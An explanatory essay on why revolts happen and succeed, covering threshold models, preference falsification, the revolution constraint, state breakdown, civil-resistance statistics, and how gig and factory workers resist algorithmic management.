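A rioter is less likely to be arrested when many others are rioting too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on this fact in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others are rioting.

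Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That one rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the same person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter. Two people would join if there were already two rioters, so the riot ends with one person. Ninety-nine members of the crowd are the same as before, but a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them.

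Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting a moment later will be F(r), and the riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds varied moderately, about six of the hundred people ended up rioting. Nearly all of them did once the standard deviation rose slightly, past about 12.2, even though the average threshold stayed the same.

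Luck can have the same effect. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, about half will produce no rioters or just one, because they happen to lack someone with threshold 0 or 1. This may partly explain why some English parishes with threshing machines rioted in 1830 while similar ones did not. Friendship also matters. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has, and he gives each friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. If 48 people out of 100 are rioting, he would normally stay out, but he joins if 15 of his 20 friends are among them.

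Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to each person's behaviour and found that the outcome became less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so easier to predict. In the second square, someone with a threshold of 2 might join a single rioter on impulse, and the riot would then spread after all. So Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how much depends on any one person. But predicting a riot still requires knowing how thresholds vary, and people seldom know their own until they have to decide whether to join.

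### Hiding what one thinks

Under a dictatorship, people can't easily tell how many others would like to protest besides those already doing so. The Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but he could get into trouble if he didn't display it. To everyone who walks past, he looks like one more supporter of the government.

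Kuran calls this preference falsification, hiding what one really wants because saying it would bring penalties. In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs the rewards and punishments from other people against the discomfort of lying. Suppose a shopkeeper in Tehran in 1977 hates the Shah, Iran's ruler, and his discomfort at pretending otherwise is 6 on some scale. While the opposition is tiny, the penalty for joining it, in lost customers and trouble with the police, is 10, so he pretends. As the opposition grows, the penalty shrinks, and once it falls below 6 he changes sides. His neighbour, who only mildly dislikes the Shah and finds pretending easy, waits longer. A convinced royalist keeps supporting the Shah until doing so has become very dangerous.

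Tullock's theory leaves out the discomfort, so the royalist should change sides as soon as he would benefit. But Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters stuck by him at great risk even after he had fallen.

A country can be calm and close to revolution at once, because each person's choice depends on how strong the opposition seems. In one of Kuran's examples, everybody supports the government in public. If people expect less than 20% of the population to join the opposition, its support falls to zero, but if they expect more than 20%, it grows until everyone has joined. Private anger can also rise without any visible change. If a fifth of the population in the example comes to want everything the opposition wants, the tipping point drops from 20% to 15%, but everybody still supports the government in public.

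Governments have good reason to stop people from finding out what others think. The Czechoslovak government polled its citizens, but every issue of its bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances", as Kuran notes in *Now out of Never* (1991).

His theory also explains why revolutions surprise the people closest to them. Lenin, then in exile in Switzerland, predicted early in 1917 that his generation would die before the revolution came. Three days before the tsar's government fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious", and the tsar's wife thought the strikers would probably stay at home if the weather were colder. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but he left Iran 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly promised that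 the monarchy would collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa ran out the following April.

Few ordinary East Germans foresaw the revolution of 1989 either. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked them, at Kuran's request, whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share was probably even lower than 5%, since people tend to believe afterwards that they saw an event coming.

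After a revolution, people who kept quiet for years have good reason to talk about their grievances, and some exaggerate how long they opposed the old government. Their accounts give historians plenty of evidence that makes the revolution look inevitable. But Kuran set out to explain revolutions that nobody expected, and he chose his cases to fit that aim. The fall of a government after a long civil war usually surprises fewer people. Outsiders also can't use his theory to tell whether a particular quiet population is hiding its real views. Sunstein, a legal scholar, applies the same combination of hidden preferences and differing thresholds to #MeToo and the acceptance of gay marriage, according to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019). Those changes surprised people in democracies, where speaking out was much safer than in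 Iran.

### When revolt would pay

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked when the poor as a group would be better off after a revolution. In the model in their 2006 book, a rich minority rules a poor majority and receives a share θ of all income. If the poor revolt, they always win, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The poor then divide the rest equally among themselves.

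The rich receive a share θ of total income Y, and a revolt would destroy a share μ of the economy. Each of the N poor people receives (1 − θ)Y/N before a revolt and (1 − μ)Y/N afterwards, so the poor gain by revolting if the rich's share is larger than the share destroyed (θ > μ). Acemoglu and Robinson call this the revolution constraint, because it limits how much income the rich can take without giving the poor a reason to revolt.

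Take a society of 10 rich and 90 poor people with a total income of $9,000 a year. The rich receive 40% of it, or $3,600, which leaves $60 for each poor person.

| Share of the economy destroyed | Income left | Each poor person's income after the revolt | Change from $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6,300 | $70 | Gains $10 |
| 40% | $5,400 | $60 | None |
| 50% | $4,500 | $50 | Loses $10 |

If a revolt would destroy 30%, the rich have reason to worry, but they can prevent it by handing over $900 a year, a quarter of their income, which gives each poor person the same $70 without a fight. In the model, then, the threat of revolution often leads to concessions instead of revolution. Greater inequality can also lead the rich to choose repression over reform, because they would lose more under a democracy.

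Apolte objects that the constraint concerns what a group would gain, when it is individuals who decide whether to revolt. Each poor person would receive the extra $10 whether or not he fought for it, so he still has a reason to stay at home. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss free riding, but then treat it as a higher value of μ and mostly assume that the poor have overcome it. In Apolte's view, this hides the main obstacle to revolution. He adds that inequality isn't necessary for a revolt, because any group that could seize enough from others might gain by revolting. He also points out that leaders such as Lenin and Castro did not come from the poor.

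The objection is fair if the model is meant to predict revolutions. But Acemoglu and Robinson say they wanted to show how the threat of revolution restrains rulers, not to give a realistic account of revolutions. The constraint is useful for that purpose because rulers can't count on free riding to protect them every year.

### How a passing threat can win a lasting reform

People can't stay on the streets for ever. They get tired, they need to earn a living, and the war or slump that brought them out ends. The rich can then stop paying what they promised during the crisis. The poor know this, so the promise may not satisfy them.

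*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why European elites gave people the vote. In the society of 100 people, a revolt that destroys 30% of the economy gives each poor person an extra $10 a year from then on, or $100 over ten years. Suppose the poor can revolt only one year in ten. Even if the rich handed over their whole income that year, each poor person would get only $40, so the poor would still revolt.

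The rich therefore have to offer something that outlasts the crisis. If they give the poor the vote, the poor can set taxes in every later year, including years when they couldn't revolt. The rich permanently lose some of their income but keep the rest.

A frequent threat of revolt can have the opposite result and let the rich keep power. If the poor can revolt every other year, the rich can give each of them $20 each time, which averages $10 a year. The poor can believe this offer because they will soon be able to enforce it again. With these figures, and counting future money the same as money today, payments are enough to prevent revolt as long as the threat returns in at least one year out of four. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, set up a welfare state in the nineteenth century but kept real power from its elected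 parliament until 1919. Britain, with a weaker labour movement, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he opposed votes for everyone and wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Revolts abroad could also frighten rulers. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

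The theory doesn't fit 1832 very well, however. In the basic model, extending the vote works as a promise only if it makes the poor a majority of voters. The Great Reform Act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to account for gradual reforms like this one. They also accept that changing values and rivalry between politicians played some part in extending the vote in Europe.

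### When the state breaks down

The American sociologist Theda Skocpol thought researchers paid too much attention to what rebels wanted. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), she compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that they happened when states broke down, not when people were angriest. Peasants had resented their landlords for centuries, and they revolted when their governments could no longer stop them.

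In Skocpol's account, a country with a more productive economy puts military pressure on a weaker one, whose government then needs more money and a better army. The administration and the army fall apart when landowners, who often hold high office, block the necessary taxes and reforms, or when the country is already losing a war. Peasants can then attack the landowners if their villages are organised well enough to act without outside leaders.

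Russia is a good test because it had two revolutions within twelve years. In 1905 workers struck and peasants burned manor houses across much of the country, but most of the army stayed loyal, and troops returning from the war against Japan helped crush the rising. In February 1917 the soldiers stationed in the capital mutinied, and the government fell within days. Russians had serious grievances both times, but in 1917 the tsar no longer had an army that would fight for him. In the 1980s the governments of Albania and North Korea were disastrous for most of their people, but Tullock thought at the time that such governments could survive indefinitely as long as their leaders stayed united.

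Iran is the hardest case for Skocpol. The Shah hadn't lost a war, and he had oil money and a large, well-equipped army. Skocpol acknowledged in 1982 that Iranians had deliberately made this revolution. Soldiers began to desert in large numbers only after huge crowds had defied them for months, so a revolt can cause a state to break down as well as result from its breakdown.

Her theory is still compatible with theories that start from individuals. When an army might refuse to shoot, protesting becomes less dangerous, and everyone's threshold falls at once. But a state's weakness matters to potential rebels only once they notice it, and a government can look strong to its own people until somebody tests it.

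### East Germany, 1953 to 1989

If these theories are roughly right, people who object to their rulers will usually stay quiet but occasionally revolt very suddenly, and experts will be bad at predicting when. East Germany followed this pattern closely. In June 1953, about 500,000 people joined a revolt that Soviet tanks helped put down. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of for 36 years, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* On 25 September 1989, several thousand people marched in Leipzig after Monday prayers at a church, and marches followed on each of the next twelve Mondays.

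The early marchers took the greatest risk, and other people could see from their numbers how many shared their views. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, although the authorities had assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers, who did not open fire. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later. Events abroad had also helped the protesters. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made clear he wouldn't send tanks to save his allies, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, so East Germans were already leaving in large numbers.

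Survey evidence suggests that grievances matter more than Tullock thought. Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, used a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents and found that political discontent was a major reason for taking part in the demonstrations, while economic discontent was not. In a reply to Lohmann, Opp also argued that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the government. If so, taking part seemed much more worthwhile to them than a realistic estimate of the odds would justify, and the free-rider calculation deterred them less. However, the survey took place after the protesters had won, and people may have remembered themselves as more confident and more political than they were, as Kuran's theory would predict.

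Discontent therefore seems to affect who joins a revolt, while the behaviour of soldiers and neighbours has more effect on when people can join. Analysts can look for some of the conditions in advance, such as a divided leadership or unpaid troops, but they can't observe thresholds that people hide from the police and may not know themselves. Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. His prediction is hard to refute, because a country without a revolt could be full of secret opponents or of people who are fairly content.

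Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment by AI for showing societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Decades without open opposition are quite normal, even where people strongly object to how they live, so its absence doesn't make the scenarios unrealistic. But it isn't safe to assume that the quiet will last. Someone who predicted each year that East Germany would have no revolution would have been right from 1954 to 1988 and wrong in 1989.

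## When people do rise, does violence help them win?

Armed revolts usually fail, and on the best-known count they fail more often than campaigns of strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. Erica Chenoweth, the political scientist best known for that finding, didn't expect it. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism in 2006 when they attended a workshop on civil resistance, the organised use of unarmed methods against those in power. The readings described one victory after another, but Chenoweth kept thinking of defeats, such as Hungary in 1956 and Tiananmen Square in 1989. Another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study to settle the matter.

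### Counting the campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, lists 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It defines a campaign as a continuous series of observable actions in pursuit of a political goal. A campaign had to have recognisable leaders, which ruled out spontaneous riots. In all but about ten cases, the goal was to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or secede, so the list leaves out the American civil rights movement.

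Campaigns counted as violent if they used significant violence, and as nonviolent if they relied mainly or entirely on unarmed methods. A campaign succeeded if it visibly helped achieve its stated goal within two years of ending. One that won only large concessions, such as a share of power, was a limited success. By these rules, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

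*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019 and treated a campaign as successful only if it won within a year of its peak. The results for the 565 campaigns that had ended were almost the same as before.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
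| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Most people who took up arms against a government in this period lost, though some won, including Mao in China and Castro in Cuba.

### Why rulers need cooperation

The usual explanation starts with Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who published *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* in 1973. Sharp argued that a ruler has no power of his own. He needs people to collect taxes, run the trains and guard the prisons, and everyone else to mostly obey. If enough of them stop, nobody carries out his orders. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, many of them ways of withdrawing cooperation.

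In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike, demanding that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three of the crossings.

Sharp's theory has a gap, because a ruler needs the cooperation of some people but not necessarily of those he oppresses. An occupier who wants land may be glad to see its inhabitants leave, and a government funded by oil can manage without many taxpayers. Oppressed people whose cooperation the ruler doesn't need have to win over someone he depends on.

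Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that followed the article, describe how unarmed campaigns can do this:

1. Joining is easier. A guerrilla has to train, hide and be willing to kill, while a Chilean who opposes the government can bang a saucepan at her own window.
2. More people therefore join, from more parts of society, and as in Granovetter's crowds, their numbers make it safer for others to follow.
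3. A large and varied crowd is likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers, officials and business owners.
4. Some of these people stop cooperating with the government. If it shoots unarmed protesters, it may drive away still more of its supporters. Soldiers who face armed rebels have more reason to stay with their units, since the rebels might kill them.
5. The government can no longer enforce its decisions, so it gives way or falls.

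In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. Some officers said afterwards they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the demonstrators. In South Africa, after years of strikes, boycotts and sanctions, many white business owners publicly supported ending apartheid.

The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Nonviolent campaigns were far more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected on a large scale, but Stephan and Chenoweth found no statistically significant evidence that nonviolent methods made such defections more likely. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections, perhaps because civilian officials or businesses changed sides instead. Soldiers may also defect because they see that the government is about to fall, in which case their defection is partly a result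 of the campaign's success.

East Timor's resistance used both armed struggle and protest against the same opponent, Indonesia. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had crushed the armed resistance and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 young activists organised protests, often during visits by prominent foreigners. In November 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession, and a British film-maker recorded it. The following year, the US Congress cut off money for training Indonesian officers. East Timorese activists also began working with Indonesians who wanted to remove their dictator, Suharto. He fell in 1998, and in 1999 almost 80% of East Timorese voters chose independence.

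Unarmed protest achieved what guerrilla war had not, but other factors helped. An economic crisis had weakened Suharto, and after militias backed by Indonesia devastated the territory following the vote, an Australian-led military force went in to restore order.

### The 3.5% rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no government had survived a campaign that drew 3.5% of the population at its peak. Activists adopted the figure as a target, especially in the United States after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people.

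At least two movements have since turned out to be exceptions. With the help of Saudi troops, Bahrain's monarchy defeated an uprising that began in 2011 and drew more than 6% of the population. Another exception, according to Harvard Magazine, was in Brunei.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, warns against treating the 3.5% figure as a goal. It describes what happened in a sample of past movements, and most of the nonviolent movements that won never reached it. Organisation, momentum and good leadership probably matter as much, and a movement often needs them before it can draw that many people.

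When 3.5% of a country marched in the past, many more people probably sympathised but stayed at home. Organisers who bring out every supporter they have could reach 3.5% without that wider support, and soldiers would then be less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

### Why campaigns now fail more often

About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s. Since 2010, 8% of violent campaigns and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones have succeeded. The nonviolent success rate fell even though people started 96 such campaigns between 2010 and 2019, more than in any earlier decade. These are the newest released figures, because Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an update to 2021 without a release date. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, reports on a narrower group, mass movements demanding democracy, and finds that about 90% have failed since 2010.

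In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers can now gather a crowd within days through social media, so they often march before they have built an organisation that can sustain a strike or negotiate. More than half of the campaigns also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and this gave governments an excuse to crack down on everyone.

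By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on what governments do. Defections have become rarer, especially among soldiers and police. Rulers have studied cases like Belgrade, and they purge officers whose loyalty they doubt or bring in outsiders with no relatives among the protesters. Russia sent troops to Kazakhstan, for example, and Belarus sent security advisers to Venezuela.

The failure of armed revolts over the same period also suggests that governments have become harder to beat, since hasty online organising can't explain why guerrillas lose. But guerrillas have also had less foreign help since the Cold War ended, when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped arming dozens of rebel groups. In the 2008 study, open support from a foreign state nearly tripled a violent campaign's chances of success.

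Unarmed crowds can still bring down governments. *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* (Thaler, 2026) lists recent successes in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar, and failures in Iran and Nicaragua. Armed rebels toppled Syria's government in December 2024, after more than a decade of civil war. In Myanmar, protesters turned to armed groups after the 2021 coup, and five years later the army seemed to be gaining the advantage.

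### Missing failures

Researchers can easily overlook a peaceful movement that the police broke up in its first month. Chenoweth and Stephan took their nonviolent cases from the literature on nonviolent resistance, then asked experts what was missing. They took most of their violent cases from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which historians are unlikely to miss. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 Latin American campaigns missing from their data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

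A few overlooked failures would hardly change the success rates. About a hundred of the original campaigns were nonviolent, so their success rate would fall from 53% to 26% only if roughly a hundred failures had been overlooked. The list of wars also leaves out armed groups that the police destroyed early, so the success rate for violence may be too high too. But missing failures could explain part of the decline since 2010. If phones and social media now record defeats that would once have gone unnoticed, measured success rates would fall even if movements did no worse than before.

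The statistical models, which try to account for differences between countries and campaigns, are much more fragile. Dworschak reran the 2011 book's eight main models and found that in three of them the advantage of nonviolence was statistically indistinguishable from zero. He then tested one of the fullest models, which uses only 134 campaigns because information on the others is incomplete. The advantage barely met a lenient test of significance, and adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made it fall short.

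That model also holds the number of participants constant. Because nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting more participants, this can hide some of its advantage. When Dworschak removed the adjustment, the advantage grew and held up even if more failed campaigns were missing from the data, but some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, go further. They found that the book misreported some results in a way that favoured its argument, and that modest changes to the models altered others. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and in August issued a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". Crabtree and Holbein, like Dworschak, dispute the claim that nonviolence has a large advantage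 everywhere, but none of them concludes that violence works better.

### Do movements choose peace when they expect to win?

Movements also choose their own methods, which would make the comparison difficult even with better data. Those that have broad support and face a wavering government have good reason to march, while those that expect a massacre may decide they need guns. Nonviolent campaigns would then win more often even if their methods made no difference.

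Chenoweth replies that most governments used force against unarmed campaigns too, and that these campaigns keep their advantage after allowing for how repressive and how well armed a government is. This answers part of the objection, but it is much harder to measure how popular a cause was before the protests began, and popularity could produce both the peaceful crowds and the victory.

The advantage of nonviolence also depends on who is protesting. Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts, whose work Borbáth and Dollbaum re-examined, found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when they come from excluded or minority ethnic groups. This fits the gap in Sharp's theory, because these groups have fewer relatives in the army and ministries.

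There is better evidence that unarmed campaigns leave more democratic governments behind. Rebel commanders who win usually have an army and are used to giving orders, and Thaler notes that most rebel victories end in authoritarian rule. Soldiers who defect can also be a danger. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit joined the protesters, the president fled, and the unit's colonel took his place.

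### Stones and burning police stations

The label "nonviolent" can mislead, because about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data had a violent fringe. In Egypt in January 2011, crowds threw stones, fought the police and burned down police stations across the country. The police withdrew, which helped protesters hold Tahrir Square in Cairo until President Mubarak resigned. Chenoweth counts Egypt as a victory for nonviolent resistance because the protesters didn't organise an armed force.

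In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots, a form of what they call "unarmed collective violence", were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Nepal looks like a similar, more recent case. In September 2025 protesters there burned the parliament building the day after police shot 19 people dead, and the prime minister resigned.

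Chenoweth argues that movements with violent fringes tend to do worse than disciplined ones. Both findings could be right without the violence itself deciding the outcome. Riots tend to break out when many people are angry, and large numbers help a movement whether or not it is violent. Harsh repression can both provoke violence and defeat a movement.

The political scientist Omar Wasow used rainfall to better isolate the effect of violent protest on voters. After Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, rain kept people indoors in some American cities but not in others. Wasow estimated that violent protests that year moved white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to elect Richard Nixon. Those rioters lived in a democracy and depended on voters' sympathy, whereas the Egyptians needed to drive the police off the streets, and violence may have helped them do that.

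### Companies and technologies

Hardly any of the campaigns in these studies tried to change a company or stop a technology. Chenoweth notes that thousands of campaigns have pursued labour rights, corporate accountability and other causes, but nobody has counted them in the same way.

Sharp's reasoning applies fairly well to companies, which also depend on the cooperation of workers, customers and suppliers. In *Can Civil Resistance Work Against Corporations?*, Chenoweth and Olsen (2016) studied Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico and Indonesia and found that lasting campaigns can change how companies behave. A company may give way more easily than a dictator because it can usually change a policy and stay in business.

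The 3.5% figure doesn't apply here, though. If 3.5% of the people in Ruth's town marched past the warehouse, the company might lose no sales, since its customers live elsewhere. A strike by a much smaller number of packers would hurt it far more.

A technology is harder to defeat in this way than a government, which can fall in an afternoon. Thousands of firms in dozens of countries may use the same software, and if one gives it up, its competitors can carry on. Opponents would therefore usually need a law against it, as Austria's opponents of nuclear power did, so they would be trying to persuade a government rather than overthrow one.

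Past campaigns are most relevant to an AI-dominated society if a government or small group rules through AI. Opponents could then hope to win over the people who keep the system running, unless machines had replaced the soldiers and officials who might defect.

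## How do workers resist being managed by algorithms?

An app assigns a food courier's deliveries, times her and calculates her pay. If her account stops working, she may never reach anyone who can explain why. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay and dismiss workers, is the nearest thing today to living under automated control. The comparison is limited because couriers can still vote, go home and look for other jobs, and people still run most of these systems. *Algorithmic Management*, a paper published by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites a representative survey in Spain and Germany, where employers most often used such software to schedule shifts. Ride-hailing apps are unusual in automating far more.

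### What the software does

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the research and found that employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, as supervisors do. It identified two methods for each.

| Purpose | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting | An Italian delivery app won't let a courier hand her shift to a colleague |
| Direct | Recommending | A map shows couriers where the app expects a rush of orders |
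| Evaluate | Recording | An Amazon warehouse scanner logs the time between one item and the next |
| Evaluate | Rating | The Spanish company Glovo gives each courier a score out of 100, based partly on customers' ratings |
| Discipline | Replacing | A taxi app shuts down the account of a driver with poor ratings |
| Discipline | Rewarding | In China, couriers who reach the rank of "King" get first choice of some well-paid orders |

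Most of these examples come from *Algorithms of Resistance* (Bonini and Treré, 2024). Bonini, Treré and four other researchers interviewed 68 couriers and drivers in India, China, Italy, Mexico and Spain between July 2020 and August 2021, and followed dozens of private chat groups with thousands of members. One researcher also worked as a courier in Mexico for two weeks.

A courier whose score dropped slightly could lose a lot of work. Until November 2020, Deliveroo let its top-ranked Italian couriers book the week's shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday. The next group had to wait until 3 p.m. and the rest until 5 p.m. Couriers who missed a busy weekend fell in the ranking, got worse shifts and found it very hard to climb back.

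Staff called dispatchers monitor the couriers and can sometimes overrule the software. In December 2020, Glovo's app gave an Italian courier an order for 47 two-litre bottles of water, which weighed 94 kilograms. The dispatcher offered her a bonus, but when she asked whether he wanted to come and do it himself, he agreed to reassign the order. Couriers can bargain like this only while they can reach someone with the authority to change the decision.

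### Comparing notes

Delivery apps generally give couriers no way to message one another, so couriers set up their own groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat. They post screenshots of what each delivery pays, which lets them tell whether an offer is low. In Turin, couriers organised by a lawyer tested how the apps hand out orders by changing one thing at a time, such as their distance from the restaurant, and noting what happened.

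Workers can resist algorithms without knowing much about computing. None of the Mexican couriers whom Bonini and Treré's team interviewed knew what an algorithm was, and the word was also unfamiliar in India, where couriers still found loopholes in the apps. Zenkl (2024), in *Exploring Algorithmic Resistance and Breaching*, cites a study in which 61% of Norwegians had little or no awareness of algorithms, and worries that researchers therefore hear only from a well-informed few. The couriers' example suggests that people who show little awareness of algorithms in a survey may still resist them.

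Bonini and Treré probably met unusually well-connected workers, however, because they found many of them through the chat groups. In surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, only 28% of app-based taxi drivers and 33% of app-based delivery workers belonged to social media groups about their work. Bonini and Treré also left out some tactics that couriers wanted to keep secret. Their book may therefore make resistance look more common, and easier for platforms to detect, than it is.

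### Refusing orders and fooling the app

On some apps, the pay for a delivery goes up each time a courier turns it down. One Italian courier urged his chat group to gather in one place and keep refusing until the pay was good enough. In China, experienced couriers rejected orders from places with bad roads or tall buildings without lifts, which pushed the platforms to pay more for those deliveries. In 2021, American drivers for DoorDash tried this on a much larger scale under the hashtag #DeclineNow. Their Facebook group had more than 26,000 members, but this doesn't show how many refused orders, and Bonini and Treré give no figures for the campaign's effect on pay.

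Refusing jobs is safest for workers who already have good ratings. At Urban Company, an Indian platform for beauty and home services, managers kept phoning women who turned down jobs, and the company blocked some of the women's accounts. The women responded by passing unwanted jobs to colleagues who needed the money, so nobody had to decline them.

Other workers deceive the app. Ankush, a 23-year-old courier in Delhi, earned less as his platforms took on more couriers. On days when Uber Eats sent him no orders, he ordered a meal as a customer, waited for the app to assign him the delivery, then cancelled the order and kept the food. He saw the meal as compensation, much as some poor villagers in Sedaka saw stolen rice as a tithe they had collected for themselves.

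Many tricks hurt other couriers instead of the company. Some people run several accounts at once, which takes orders from their colleagues. Others pay 30 to 50 euros a month for a program that grabs shifts the moment they appear. These tactics wouldn't count as everyday resistance under Scott's definition, because the person who loses is another courier. They also favour workers with money and technical skill. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, also disputes the assumption that such tactics are equally open to everyone.

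Platforms respond to workers' tactics. Glovo brought in facial recognition to stop people from sharing or multiplying accounts, although a courier in Naples told his chat group that he had got three accounts past it. In Indonesia, drivers for the Gojek platform used unofficial apps that fixed faults and added functions they wanted. Gojek copied some of these improvements, so the drivers got a better app and the company saved on research.

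Dasgupta et al. (2026) argue in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* that workers may have less and less room to act because platforms keep adapting to their tactics. There is good reason to expect this, since a platform can change the rules for every courier in a country overnight, whereas Donald Roy's managers had to time each job again before they could change its rate. But thousands of couriers then see the change at the same time and start telling each other what they have noticed.

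### Jokes in a German factory

For *Cybernetic proletarianization* (2021), the sociologist Simon Schaupp studied four German companies between 2017 and 2019, including some whose workers shared a building and had more protection than couriers. He worked on an assembly line at an electrical manufacturer and as a bicycle courier, and joined meetings of works councils, the elected bodies that represent German employees, at a chemical company and an online retailer. He also drew on 55 interviews, half of them at other companies.

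Schaupp concluded that the software at the electrical factory had isolated workers and left them with nobody to laugh at. Earlier, when a foreman complained about their talking, workers had mimed a Hitler moustache behind his back. Six months later, a screen had replaced him. It showed Schaupp each step, timed him in tenths of a second and alerted him when he fell below his average speed. When he leaned over to make a joke, his neighbour was staring at his own screen.

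He later changed his mind. Schaupp's *From the Führer to the Sex Toy* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2023) describes how the workers began to mock the equipment. When the lights meant to show them which part to pick up blinked wildly, they danced, and from then on they said they worked "at the disco". They named a transport robot "Fiffi", a typical German name for a stupid dog, because it kept hitting the shelves. They gave the name "the sex toy" to a glove that tracked their hands and vibrated when they made a mistake.

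The jokes let workers find out who shared their opinion, and anyone who got into trouble could say he hadn't meant it. Some workers went on to manipulate the algorithms or take unauthorised breaks, and a few committed sabotage. Management abandoned the glove because of the workers' resistance.

Schaupp thinks the ridicule built the solidarity that made the rest of the resistance possible. A study of one factory can't prove that, since people who already trust each other also joke more. This factory had a works council, and its union membership was about typical for German metalworking, where membership is high. Couriers on temporary contracts would have found it harder to get rid of the glove.

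The workers in the four companies also resisted for different reasons. At the two manufacturers, most workers objected to the humiliation of constant monitoring more than to any threat to their pay, and one said, "I feel like a robot". Trade union policy hardly addressed this complaint. At the courier company and the retailer, where even full-time workers could need welfare payments, workers fought mainly over pay and conditions.

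### Strikes, courts and quitting

*Resilience through resistance* (Williams and Rani, 2026) combines ILO surveys from 2017 to 2023 with other researchers' studies of platform work. It cites an index that recorded 1,938 protests by taxi, delivery and courier workers in 57 countries between 2017 and 2022. But in the ILO's surveys, only about 9% of app-based taxi drivers and 3% of delivery workers had joined a protest, a mass log-out or a similar action. Among taxi drivers, the share ranged from a third in Morocco to none in Uganda.

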